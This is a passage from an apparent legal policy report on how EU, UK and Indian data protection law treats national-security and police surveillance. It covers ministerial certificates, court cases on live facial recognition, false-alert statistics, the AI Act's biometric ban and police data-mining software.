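If the agency tapped the cable into the city with its own equipment, EU privacy law would not apply, and the data protection regulator would have no powers under it. A resident could still rely on the national constitution and on the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which has its own standards for bulk interception. But telecoms companies own most cables. If the law makes the company copy the traffic for the agency, the 2020 rule applies. If the company only has to unlock a door, it processes no data, and it is less certain whether the rule applies.

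The agency could instead rely on a law that compels the phone company to deliver the records. EU law would then apply, and under *Privacy International* the compelling law would probably be invalid, because the request covers a whole city without distinguishing between people. The government could still order the company to store the records during a serious threat, and the agency could request specific ones. The judgment arose from British rules, and Britain left the EU's legal order less than three months later.

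The hardest case arises when the police already hold the records and the agency asks for a copy. Vogiatzoglou argues that EU data protection law still applies when the agency obtains data that police or a private company first collected, so its AI would have to respect both that law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In a later article, she and Tzanou call this broad reading debatable. A narrow reading of the 2020 judgments would cover only the duties that states impose on telecoms companies.

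The Law Enforcement Directive gives some support to the narrow reading. Under its Article 9, the GDPR applies when police data is used for a non-police purpose, unless that purpose falls outside EU law. The police would still need a legal basis for handing over the records, so a resident might find it easier to challenge the transfer than anything the agency did afterwards.

The agency would get much the same records whichever route it took, and could run the same software on them. The court's test does not depend on how many people the software covers or how much it infers about them.

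### Arguments over the exclusion

Governments' first argument for the exclusion is that the treaty never gave the EU power over national security, and that a judge in Luxembourg does not answer to voters when an attack succeeds. The EU's Court of Justice replies that states may define their security interests and choose their measures, but cannot escape EU law simply by naming security as the purpose. That reply is persuasive where a law gives orders to private companies, whose handling of data the EU already regulates. It is weaker for an agency's own interception of communications, and the court has not tried to extend it that far.

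The need for secrecy can justify lifting particular duties, such as telling people about the files held on them. Jurić reports that during the AI Act negotiations, governments successfully argued against listing some police systems in a public register, because criminals and hostile states could learn what the police were able to do. National security agencies have even more to hide than the police. But secrecy doesn't explain why an agency should be free of the duty to keep data secure, or why a judge with security clearance should not inspect its software.

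Defenders of the exclusion also say it does not leave agencies above the law, because national courts still have jurisdiction over them. A 2023 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court is good evidence for this. It found police data analysis with Palantir software in two states unconstitutional, without mentioning the EU's Law Enforcement Directive. The French courts, however, accepted a state of threat that has lasted for decades. EU law also gives claimants a protection that national law may not provide, because a national judge cannot temporarily keep a blanket storage law in force to give the government time once the law is found incompatible with EU law.

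Critics of the exclusion respond that national security has no agreed definition. The CJEU defines it as protecting the essential functions of the state from activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. Its definition of public security, which EU law does cover, also refers to threats to institutions and essential services, and terrorism falls under both. The court separates the two largely by timing, since a national security threat must be present or foreseeable, while the risk to public security is general and permanent. Vogiatzoglou doubts that anyone can apply this distinction when putting an AI system on the market, because the maker cannot know which kind of threat its customers will face.

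The reply to the concern about vagueness is that vague terms are common in law and courts can limit how far they stretch. A government must show specifically why it needs to depart from EU law, and the EU's Court of Justice interprets such departures strictly. This check works only if someone brings a case and the national judge is willing to question the threat assessment. The French experience gives some reason to doubt that this will happen.

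Another objection is that national security agencies and police buy the same tools. If a company sells a face-matching system to both, the AI Act applies to the police version. Vogiatzoglou thinks this may limit the harm from the exclusion, because agencies often depend on commercial software and few companies will want to build a separate product that doesn't comply with the Act. She suspects the exclusion may turn out to be more an assertion of power than something governments use.

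The EU AI Act seems to affect how developers design and test these systems, but not how agencies use them. Under its preamble, in a copy published by the Dresden data protection firm DATUREX, a system sold for civilian or police use leaves the Act's scope when it is used for national security. An agency might therefore receive a well-documented, properly tested product and then use it in ways that the Act forbids for police.

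Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou argue that the EU applies a double standard. The CJEU has judged American surveillance against EU rights when deciding whether companies may send data to the United States, but it cannot review direct interception by France or Germany.

### Starting from the person affected

Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou would apply EU law whenever a national security measure monitored people in the EU or processed their personal data. They borrow the idea from the GDPR, which foreign companies must follow if they monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. The court instead looks at which body handles the data, while governments want the purpose of the surveillance to decide whether EU law applies.

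Their main examples are tools that the present test does not cover. An agency that buys Palantir's analysis software, or the Pegasus spyware that gives its operator full access to a phone, relies on a private company but imposes no duty on a telecoms provider, so on a narrow reading EU privacy law does not apply. Pegasus is a tool for targeted surveillance, so only the Palantir example bears directly on mass surveillance. Under the proposal, EU law would cover both cases and all three routes to the port city's records.

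They answer the objection based on Article 4(2) much as the court did, saying that states would still choose their own security measures and the court would review only the effect on rights. They admit that the lack of a legal basis is harder to overcome. They would prefer the EU to amend the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive, but concede this is unrealistic while governments are pushing the other way. Failing that, they want the court to rely directly on the right to data protection in the Charter and in Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

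That second route looks weak. Article 16 lets the EU regulate member states' handling of data only in activities "which fall within the scope of Union law", and the Charter binds states only when they are implementing EU law. Relying on either provision therefore assumes an answer to the question the proposal is meant to settle. The two scholars reply that states cannot decide alone, and in general terms, to set aside a right the treaties protect.

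Even if the proposal succeeded, agencies could still carry out mass surveillance. The GDPR allows states to restrict people's rights for national security, and the court has accepted blanket storage of phone records during a serious threat. But an agency would have to show that each restriction was necessary, which EU law does not currently require when the agency taps a cable itself.

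## Exemptions that must be justified, and ministerial certificates

The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 already does, on paper, much of what Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou want from EU law. It covers the intelligence services, even when they intercept communications themselves, and exempts them from a duty only where national security requires it. The exemptions for police forces and ordinary bodies have the same structure. The Act's weak point is that a minister can sign a certificate that largely cuts short any check on the reasons for an exemption.

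People trying to see their own files have brought most of the court cases on these exemptions, and none of the cases below dealt with AI or bulk collection. But the same exemptions would apply to a database that an agency searches with AI.

### What each exemption lifts

The Act's three national security exemptions differ mainly in which duties they leave in place.

| | Ordinary bodies (section 26) | Police and prosecutors (section 78A) | Intelligence services (section 110) |
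|---|---|---|---|
| Duties it can lift | Most principles, all individual rights, breach reporting, rules on sending data abroad | Most principles, all individual rights, breach reporting, some rules on sending data abroad | Most principles, all individual rights, breach reporting |
| Regulator's powers | Can lift some | Can lift some | Can lift some |
| Duties that remain | A lawful basis, accountability, adjusted rules on security and sensitive data | Lawfulness, accountability, the full rules on sensitive data | A lawful basis, a further condition for sensitive data, accountability, security |

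All three can lift the requirements of purpose limitation and data minimisation, as well as the rights concerning automated decisions. The rules on sensitive data that still apply matter most for the police. A force matching faces in a terrorism case must still show that the matching is strictly necessary, but section 78A could exempt it from the rule against keeping more images than it needs.

Section 78A of the *Data Protection Act 2018* also covers the regulator's notices and its powers of entry and inspection. Where national security requires it, a police force can therefore be exempt from the powers the regulator would use to check whether the exemption is needed. The regulator, the ICO, takes a more optimistic view of the parallel rule for the intelligence services, maintaining in its *Exemptions* guide that it keeps all its powers wherever using them would not harm national security.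 It has also agreed a memorandum with the government on how it will handle complaints.

### A real possibility of harm

The ICO reads "required" as "reasonably necessary" and expects each body to apply the exemption one duty at a time. The body has to consider what would happen if it complied with each duty, and it must comply where it could do so without harm.

The threshold for harm is low, however. A body needs only "a real possibility of an adverse effect" on national security, and the effect need not be direct or immediate. It can rely on hypothetical scenarios if they are realistic and credible. Following freedom of information cases, the ICO accepts that harmless-looking facts may help terrorists who piece them together.

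In one of the ICO's examples, a man under covert counter-terrorism investigation asks a police force for his data. The force refuses, records its reasons and tells him only that he can complain or go to court. When he asks again after the investigation ends, the force reconsiders and refuses again, this time to protect its sources and other inquiries.

The test helps people even less when an agency isn't watching them. If MI5 told people when it held nothing on them, anyone who received a vaguer reply could guess that it held a file. So it gives everyone the same answer, which neither confirms nor denies that a file exists. The ICO lets agencies adopt this as a general policy, provided they look for special circumstances in each case.

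All the ICO's worked examples on national security concern individuals asking about their data. The meaning of "case by case" is less clear for minimisation in a database of ten million people. An agency could argue that any record might matter once combined with others, and AI that finds links in ordinary records makes this more plausible. The ICO could reply that accepting this argument would allow agencies to keep everything, which is the kind of blanket use its guidance rules out. No tribunal has had to choose between these positions in the cases described here.

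### What a certificate does

Under section 27 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, a cabinet minister or one of two senior law officers can sign a national security certificate, which is "conclusive evidence" that the exemption is required. A judge hearing an access claim therefore cannot ask whether national security was at stake. The certificate can describe the data in general terms and cover future data as well as past.

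The Home Office's *The Data Protection Act 2018 National Security Certificates* (2020) advises bodies applying for a certificate to attach a draft for the minister to sign, explain why they need an exemption from each provision, and propose a term of no more than five years. Bodies can use the exemption without a certificate, and most decide for themselves whether it applies, so the number of certificates is a poor guide to how often they use it.

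The ICO must publish a record of every certificate, but a minister can withhold the text. In July 2026 the ICO's *National security certificates* page listed six, all signed in June and July 2024 and none covering a police force. MI5, MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ each had two, one for the agency and one for outside organisations working with it.

The certificate James Cleverly signed for MI5 as Secretary of State covers all the personal data MI5 processes in performing its functions, including operational files, vetting records and camera footage of its buildings. It also covers companies that process data on MI5's behalf under the intelligence rules, which would include a supplier running an AI model over MI5's records.

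The certificate lifts the duties to be transparent and to keep data accurate, the rights concerning automated decisions, and the ICO's powers to demand information or enter premises. It does not cover purpose limitation, data minimisation or the limit on how long data is stored, though the Act would have allowed Cleverly to include them. MI5 can still claim an exemption from those three, but without a certificate covering them it would have to justify the claim with evidence.

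### Baker and the appeals that followed

Anyone "directly affected" by a certificate can appeal against it. Appeals now go to the Upper Tribunal, which can quash the certificate only if the minister had no reasonable grounds for issuing it. A person already in court over their data can also argue that a generally worded certificate doesn't cover that data.

The leading case began in July 2000, when Norman Baker, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked MI5 for any data it held on him. He soon received an anonymous letter saying that MI5 had a file on him linked to his environmental campaigning. MI5 refused to confirm or deny this, relying on a certificate that the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, had signed ten days after Baker's request.

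In *Norman Baker MP v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the Information Tribunal quashed the certificate on 1 October 2001 because it let MI5 refuse every request for personal data without considering any of them individually. Both sides agreed that MI5 could safely release some of the data it held, and the tribunal had no evidence that considering each request would be too much work. In its view, the basic defect was that the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, had defined the exempt data by MI5's purpose in holding it rather than by the consequences of releasing it. Baker had not challenged the policy of neither confirming nor denying as such, and the tribunal did not order MI5 to answer him.

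Straw's successor, David Blunkett, signed a new certificate ten weeks later. It covered MI5's work just as broadly but added a proviso that MI5 must consider each request. Cleverly's 2024 certificate has the same proviso. Blunkett's certificate left the duty of accuracy in place, but the exemption has since widened to cover it. That change matters more once software is used to infer people's politics or associates.

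Peter Hitchens, a conservative journalist, tested the new wording by asking for files on his time as a student Marxist in the early 1970s. He pointed out that MI5's reply was almost identical to the one it had sent Baker. In *Peter Hitchens v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, decided in August 2003, the Information Tribunal agreed that the revised certificate would probably have exactly the same effect in practice, but upheld it. The members suspected that MI5 could safely give a straight answer in some cases, but they could not define those cases. In a related appeal, Tony Gosling had objected that MI5 would be "judge and jury" in its own cause. The panel answered that he and Hitchens could complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a separate body that hears cases against the intelligence agencies.

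*Baker* therefore does not meet the strict test for a constraint. MI5 had to add a step to its procedure, but the judges who reviewed that step expected MI5 to keep sending the same replies.

The regulator, the ICO, had more success in challenging a certificate. After the Home Office's immigration directorate withheld part of a man's file, the ICO demanded the missing passages so that it could check the claim. Blunkett signed a certificate to stop it. The tribunal quashed that certificate in 2005, and the High Court's *The Queen on the application of SSHD v The Information Tribunal* (2006) upheld the decision. The court held that the ICO may check whether a body has claimed the exemption properly, and may appeal against a certificate that obstructs this check. It rejected the government's argument that the ICO had no role in assessing national security claims. The Home Secretary could still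 issue a new certificate after deciding that the papers were too sensitive even for the ICO to see.

Judges have since shown ministers considerable deference. Robert Fryers and Seamus Hogg, who had been interned in Northern Ireland in the 1970s, asked for their files in 2013 and received heavily redacted copies. Both argued that they had been in the room when much of the evidence was given. In *Robert Fryers & Anor v The Secretary of State for Northern Ireland* (2024), decided more than ten years after the requests, the Upper Tribunal accepted that they probably had been, but dismissed their appeals. It could rule only on whether the minister's assessment was lawful, and it gave her a wide margin. The judges examined the redactions line by line and questioned two police officers, but they did so in a closed session, after refusing to appoint a security-cleared lawyer to argue for the two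 men.

### The immigration exemption

Campaigners had more success against the wording of another exemption in the 2018 Act. This exemption let bodies set aside people's data rights where complying would be likely to prejudice "effective immigration control". In the exemption's first year or so, the Home Office relied on it in roughly 60% of the access requests it handled from people with immigration cases, according to figures that emerged in the litigation. People fighting a refusal or a deportation often need their Home Office files to find any mistakes officials made.

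Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, and the3million, which represents EU citizens in the UK, challenged the immigration exemption and lost in the High Court in 2019. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in May 2021. Article 23 of the UK GDPR requires a law that restricts people's rights to contain specific provisions on matters such as its scope and safeguards against abuse, and the exemption contained little more than a test of prejudice. The court gave ministers until the end of January 2022 to fix it.

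Ministers limited the exemption to the Home Secretary's own department and promised to follow a policy document on its use. In December 2023 the Court of Appeal found that this was still not enough, because the safeguards belonged in legislation rather than in a policy that the Home Secretary could rewrite. New regulations followed in March 2024. They require the Home Office to decide each case separately, weigh the person's rights and any vulnerability, record its reasons and normally tell the person that it has used the exemption.

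This comes closer to constraining the government than *Baker* does. Councils and other bodies lost the exemption, and the Home Office must now follow binding rules. The 60% figure predates both rewrites, so it doesn't show whether the Home Office now refuses fewer people.

### Police working under the intelligence rules

Parliament relaxed the separation between police and intelligence data while the courts were tightening the immigration exemption. Since 17 November 2025, a police force can process data jointly with an intelligence service under that service's rules if the Secretary of State gives a designation notice.

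Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, set out the case for the change in a Lords debate in September 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). A police force and an intelligence service investigating the same suspects could not share one dataset, because different rules applied to each. Each had to keep its own copy and send the other updates. Reports on the Manchester Arena and Fishmongers' Hall attacks had drawn attention to similar problems. The opposition's spokesman supported the change, and no other peer spoke.

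Ministers chose 23 kinds of body that may apply for a notice. The list goes well beyond counter-terrorism police and includes HM Revenue & Customs, the prison and probation services and the Parole Board. Hanson declined to explain individual choices, citing their sensitivity, but stressed that a notice covers only the processing described in the application, so it doesn't open all of a body's records to MI5.

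Sections 82A to 82E of the *Data Protection Act 2018* set the conditions for a notice. The force and the intelligence service must apply together and explain why national security requires the arrangement. The Secretary of State must consult the ICO but need not follow its advice. A notice lasts up to five years, and the minister can issue another when it ends. The same minister reviews the notice every year and must withdraw it once it is no longer necessary. The ICO publishes a record of the notice, leaving out its text if the minister decides that publishing it would be harmful. A person directly affected can appeal on the same narrow grounds as for a certificate.

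No published notice had been found by mid-2026. The ICO's certificates page listed none in July 2026, though the ICO may record notices elsewhere. The law does not mention AI, but one shared dataset is much easier to analyse with AI than two sets of records held under different rules. The MI5 certificate may also cover a shared dataset, because it applies to public authorities that process data under the intelligence rules for MI5's functions, where MI5 is the controller.

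### India's exemption by notification

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 has no equivalent of the ICO's test. Section 17(2) lets the central government name a state body in a notification, which removes that body's processing from the scope of the whole Act. The permitted grounds are India's sovereignty and integrity, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, and preventing incitement to related offences. The exemption also covers the central government's use of any data that the body passes to it.

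A 2019 bill on the same subject would have required the government to record its reasons in writing and prescribe safeguards and oversight for each exempt agency. The 2023 Act dropped those conditions. A separate provision already exempts bodies that investigate crime from most duties, so notification matters most for agencies seeking exemption from the rest, including the duty to keep data secure.

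A government notification of November 2025 allowed the new data protection board to be set up at once, but section 17 and most of the duties it lifts take effect only in May 2027. On that timetable, no body can use the exemption before then. In February 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear petitions against parts of the Act but did not suspend it. Much of that dispute concerns a different clause, which narrows the public's right to government information. A challenge to an exemption notification would probably rest on the court's 2017 ruling that privacy is a fundamental right, which the state may restrict only by law, for a legitimate aim and in proportion to it.

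| Power | Who decides | Who can review it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK exemption without a certificate | The body holding the data | ICO and the courts | A real possibility that complying would harm national security |
| UK certificate | A minister | Upper Tribunal | Reasonable grounds |
| UK joint-processing notice | A minister, after consulting the ICO | Upper Tribunal | Reasonable grounds |
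| UK immigration exemption since 2024 | Home Office | ICO and the courts | Likely prejudice to immigration control, weighed against the person's rights |
| India, section 17(2) | Central government | Courts, under the constitution | One of the listed grounds, with no test of harm for each duty |

The Indian design has some advantages for a government. An agency knows in advance whether it is exempt and spends no time on requests it would refuse anyway. A notification is also public, so voters can at least see which bodies are exempt, whereas a British force that uses section 78A keeps its reasons in its own files. While the 2018 Act was still a bill, Privacy International's *National security certificates* made the related objection that a minister could exempt processing in general terms and into the future without transparency or oversight.

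The duty to give reasons has nonetheless led to some small concessions in Britain. When the ICO pressed the Home Office over the immigration file, officials reviewed the four passages they had withheld and decided that the exemption did not cover one. In Northern Ireland, officials left unredacted the allegations that Fryers and Hogg already had on paper, following a review of the first certificates. India's Act would not require officials at an agency the government had notified to reconsider in this way. In both British cases, though, someone already knew that a file existed and was prepared to argue about it for years.

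## Police face recognition and automated data analysis

Police who scan faces in a shopping street rarely need to claim an exemption, because they already operate under looser law-enforcement rules, and anyone who objects has to show that the police broke those rules. The rules are strictest for biometric data, which face recognition requires. The leading court cases, though, have depended more on human rights law and on whether the police had written down who they were looking for and where.

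### What the Law Enforcement Directive still demands

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive keeps most of the ordinary data protection principles in some form, including purpose limitation and minimisation. Police must, as far as possible, keep records of suspects, victims and witnesses separate. They must log who consults the data and assess the risks before they introduce an intrusive new technology. If a force refuses to show someone their file, that person can ask the data protection regulator to check it on their behalf. A separate regulation covers Europol, the EU's police agency.

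Article 10, the part of the directive that matters most for cameras, lets police use biometric data to identify someone only where this is "strictly necessary", safeguards are in place and, normally, a law authorises it. The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in January 2023, in the case of a Bulgarian woman accused of taking part in a tax fraud who had refused to let police photograph her, fingerprint her and take her DNA. Bulgarian law required all three of everyone formally accused of an intentional offence. The court held that such a blanket rule breaches the directive, because police must ask in each case whether they need the data and whether something less intrusive would do.

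That test is harder to apply to a camera than to a suspect at a police station. The camera turns every passing face into a string of numbers, and nearly all of those people are of no interest to the police. Britain kept the same test after leaving the EU. South Wales Police argued that it was not handling sensitive data about people who matched nobody, but the High Court rejected this in 2019, so the force must justify scanning passers-by as well as suspects. A force can still argue that no other method would find a wanted man in a crowd, and the "strictly necessary" test does not limit how many other faces it may scan to find him.

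### Bridges and the missing rules

The first big legal test of police face recognition came in Cardiff. Ed Bridges believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face at a protest and while he was Christmas shopping, according to the Law Gazette. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

The appeal judges objected mainly that the force's rules left too much to individual officers. The watchlist could include "other persons where intelligence is required", which might mean anybody, and officers had no written guidance on how to choose a location. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the later judgment on London's police, call these gaps the "who question" and the "where question". The Court of Appeal also found that the force had not properly assessed the privacy risks and had never satisfied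 itself that the software was free of bias by race or sex.

The court rejected Bridges's proportionality argument. The judges thought the effect on a passer-by was negligible if the software found no match, largely because it then deleted the person's data almost at once. They added that the effect did not carry more weight just because the cameras affected many other people in the same way.

This last point is probably the most important in the case for mass surveillance, because if scanning one face does almost no harm and the harms do not add up, then scanning a million faces does almost no harm either. The argument is reasonable for harms that fall on people separately, such as a moment's loss of privacy, but much less convincing for harms that arise from the scale of a system, such as people staying away from demonstrations because they expect cameras at all of them. The Metropolitan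 Police's policy departs from the court's view, as it treats scanning as less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects.

South Wales Police did not appeal. It rewrote its policies, had the software tested and resumed using it. The ruling narrowed the watchlists and gave other forces a guide to writing a policy that would withstand a legal challenge.

### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

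On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, to his brother's face on the Metropolitan Police's watchlist. Officers doubted that they had the right man but questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He showed them a photograph of his passport on his phone. The stop lasted more than 20 minutes, according to *Facial recognition fight*, an account by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that backed his case.

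Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the group's director, sued in May 2024. The force replaced its policy that September, and they amended their claim to challenge the new one. The new policy allows live face recognition at crime or missing-person "hotspots", to protect major events and critical infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. A senior officer must approve each deployment in writing after considering whether it is proportionate. The software deletes unmatched faces immediately, and the force deletes the watchlist within 24 hours.

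The claimants mainly challenged the hotspots. The force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and can treat one as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rise in its crime rate, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Because that measure is relative, even the safest part of London has hotspots. The force may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot.

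Some geometry shows why the claimants thought this covered most of the city. Each hexagon covers about 0.1 square kilometres, or about 0.75 with a 300-metre margin around it. If the hotspots were spread out evenly, a quarter of the hexagons with their margins would cover the whole city. Crime is clustered, so the true share is smaller, and the margin counts only where it contains an access route. The judges refused to admit the claimants' expert report on the question because the cameras' reach did not settle whether the policy was lawful.

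The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. Applying human rights law, the judges asked whether the policy left decisions to "whim, caprice, malice or predilection", and found that its rules on purpose, watchlists, places and approval prevented this. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), a broad power can be lawful if clear rules govern its use. The claimants had objected that "operational experience" could make almost anywhere a hotspot, but the judges read the phrase as the force's collective, evidence-based experience, not one officer's hunch.

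The claimants did not argue that the scanning was disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty, and they did not challenge the use of live facial recognition at major events. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) concludes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The judgment establishes that the Met's rules are clear enough, but a later claimant could still argue that following them produces too much scanning. Thompson said he would seek to appeal.

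Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with narrowing the policy, which no longer includes broad watchlist categories such as the "associates" of people already listed. The timing makes this less certain, because the judges record that the force had decided on a review in March 2024, two months before the claim but after it had stopped Thompson. The force also paid him a settlement. The narrower watchlist categories have lasted and would count as a limit on who the police may look for, but the number of people the cameras scan has not fallen.

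### A peaceful protester on the Moscow metro

The European Court of Human Rights went further than the British courts by asking whether face recognition was justified at all. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of this on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration.

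In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the Russian government would not say whether the police had used face recognition to identify Nikolay Glukhin. The European Court of Human Rights inferred that they had, because nothing else explained how they had found him so quickly. That inference matters for future cases because few people can prove that the police used software to identify them.

In *Glukhin v Russia* (July 2023) the court unanimously found violations of Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. It doubted that Russian law limited the technology enough, but decided the case on necessity. Police had used a highly intrusive tool against a peaceful man who endangered nobody, and the court held that live face recognition needs the highest level of justification. The judgment did not protect people in Moscow, because Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022, but it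 set the standard that the court applies to the remaining 46 states. That standard would help a protester far more than it would help Thompson, whose brother was wanted for a serious offence.

### How many alerts are wrong

Whether scanning is justified depends partly on how often it picks out the wrong person. Suppose a force scans 1,000,000 faces, of which 100 belong to people on its watchlist. The software detects 90% of them and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else. That produces 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so officers would stop about 11 innocent people for each wanted one. Most alerts are false, despite the low false match rate, because almost everyone scanned is not on the watchlist.

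Current systems do much better than 0.1%.

| Setting | Faces scanned | False alerts per million faces | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test, watchlist of 10,000 | n/a | about 170 | n/a |
| Laboratory test, watchlist of 1,000 | n/a | about 17 | n/a |
| Met, January to September 2024 | n/a | about 30 | n/a |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | about 3 | 962 |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | about 2 | 173 |
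| London rail police trial | over 500,000 | about 2 | 0 |

The laboratory figures come from a 2023 National Physical Laboratory study that Holgate and Farbey describe. In that study, a watchlist ten times as long produced about ten times as many false matches, since each added face is another that a scanned person might resemble. The Met has since raised the similarity score that triggers an alert from 0.6 to 0.64, which probably explains much of the later improvement. At three false alerts per million, the example above would yield 90 true alerts and 3 false ones.

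The arrest figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) and, for Croydon, SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). They amount to roughly one arrest for every 3,000 faces. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports the single false alert in Croydon.

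Accuracy alone does not make a system useful, however. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the rail police spent £320,000 on scanning, which produced one false match and led directly to no arrests. The software made one mistake in half a million faces, but if hardly anyone on the watchlist passes the camera, one mistake is enough to make the results look very poor.

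A correct alert can also lead to no arrest. The Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists five sessions in Manchester city centre between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026. The cameras scanned about 114,000 faces, compared them with watchlists of around 9,000 people and produced 55 alerts. Officers confirmed 52 as correct, recorded none as false and made 14 arrests.

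None of these figures include the wanted people who walked past undetected, because nobody knows how many there were. Raising the similarity score required for an alert reduces false alerts but makes the software miss more people, so the Met's record of false alerts covers only one of the two kinds of error.

There is also some evidence that the remaining errors fall unevenly. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, eight out of ten false alerts in the Met's annual report involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. By a simple calculation, chance alone would produce at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time if half the people scanned were Black, and well under 1% of the time if a quarter were. The force's claim therefore depends heavily on what share of the people scanned were Black,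 or on its having used a different test. The software may not be the cause of the imbalance, since a watchlist with many Black faces would also produce more false matches among Black passers-by.

### Britain's planned statute

No British statute deals specifically with police face recognition. The government consulted on one from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its plans on 4 November 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises a law that would let police use the technology only when officers believe wanted people "could be present" in an area. A new watchdog would set standards with ministers and could ask a court for an injunction against a force that breaks the rules.

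The watchdog would be a real change, because at present someone like Thompson has to sue. The proposed test for using the cameras looks weak, since wanted people could be present in almost any busy part of London. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plans, but his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists what they leave undecided, including how the law will define necessity and proportionality and whether the watchdog will have enough money. As of 17 November, the government had not put the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the rules, before Parliament.

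The government has spent £11 million on tripling the number of face recognition vans in England and Wales. The Met plans to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. It had made more than 2,100 arrests using face recognition by April, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

In November, 100 of its officers began a trial of handheld face recognition, which Big Brother Watch (2026) condemned for scanning people without their consent. An officer with a phone chooses whom to scan, so this is closer to a stop on the street than to mass surveillance. But the officer also uses their own judgment to decide "who" and "where", which the *Bridges* judges wanted rules to settle.

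### The AI Act's ban and its exceptions

By contrast, Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids police to use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack. Finally, they may use it to find suspects in listed crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Theft is not a listed crime, so the Met's hotspot watchlists, which may include people suspected of theft or immigration offences, would be unlawful in France or Germany.

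A police force in an EU country has to get through several steps before it can use an exception:

1. Its country must have passed a law allowing the exception. Without one, the ban is total.
2. The force must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.
3. A court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if the answer is no they must stop and delete everything.
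4. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the particular person they are looking for, and no decision that harms someone legally may rest on its output alone.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the penalties since that August. Systems used solely for national security fall outside the Act.

The Act sets much looser rules for police who record a crowd and search the footage afterwards than for live matching. It treats such searches as a high-risk use, which means police need approval from a judge or administrative authority within 48 hours, except when identifying a suspect for the first time. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), a contribution by the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan, calls the distinction arbitrary because police could identify everyone at a protest from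 a recording. There is some justification for treating the two differently, since only live matching lets officers intercept a person on the spot, but the delay makes little difference to a demonstrator worried about ending up on a list.

### Hungary and the banned march

Hungary tested that distinction within weeks of the ban. In March 2025 its parliament outlawed assemblies that breach a law against showing homosexuality to minors, aiming at the annual Budapest Pride march. People who attended a banned assembly could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The same legislation let police use face recognition to identify people who had committed any petty offence, including attending a banned assembly.

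If officers matched marchers' faces during the event, they would clearly break Article 5, because attending a march is not a listed crime and nobody is missing or in danger. But the Hungarian system works from still images, which police send to a forensic institute to compare with photographs in official records. The government could therefore argue that it identifies people after the event. Digital rights groups replied that the Act's definition of "real-time" includes matching after a short delay, so that police cannot use such delays to avoid the ban.

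If the government were right about the timing, the AI Act would not protect marchers until December 2027. They would have to rely on the Law Enforcement Directive and its test of strict necessity, which identifying thousands of peaceful people in order to fine them seems very unlikely to pass. *Glukhin*, which also concerned a small fine for a peaceful protest, supports the same conclusion. Marchers would have to make both arguments in court, and a court would normally rule long after the march.

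The march went ahead on 28 June 2025, after Budapest's mayor declared it a city event, and drew well over 100,000 people. Police announced in July that they would not pursue those who had attended. Prosecutors later charged the mayor. Nobody had enforced EU law by then, so the turnout probably protected the marchers more than the Act did. The turnout also suggests that the threat of face recognition does not always keep people at home, though there is no way to count those it did deter.

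### Software that searches police files

Police use data-mining software to draw new conclusions from records they already hold. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set the clearest limits on this practice in its ruling of 16 February 2023 on laws in Hesse and Hamburg. Police in Hesse used a platform built on Palantir's Gotham thousands of times a year to connect files kept in separate databases. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had not started using it.

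The court held that this kind of analysis interferes with privacy separately from any interference caused by collecting the data. For example, a witness to a burglary might give her phone number so that detectives can call her. If software later links that number to a suspect's contacts, the police learn something about her that she never told them and that no officer had noticed.

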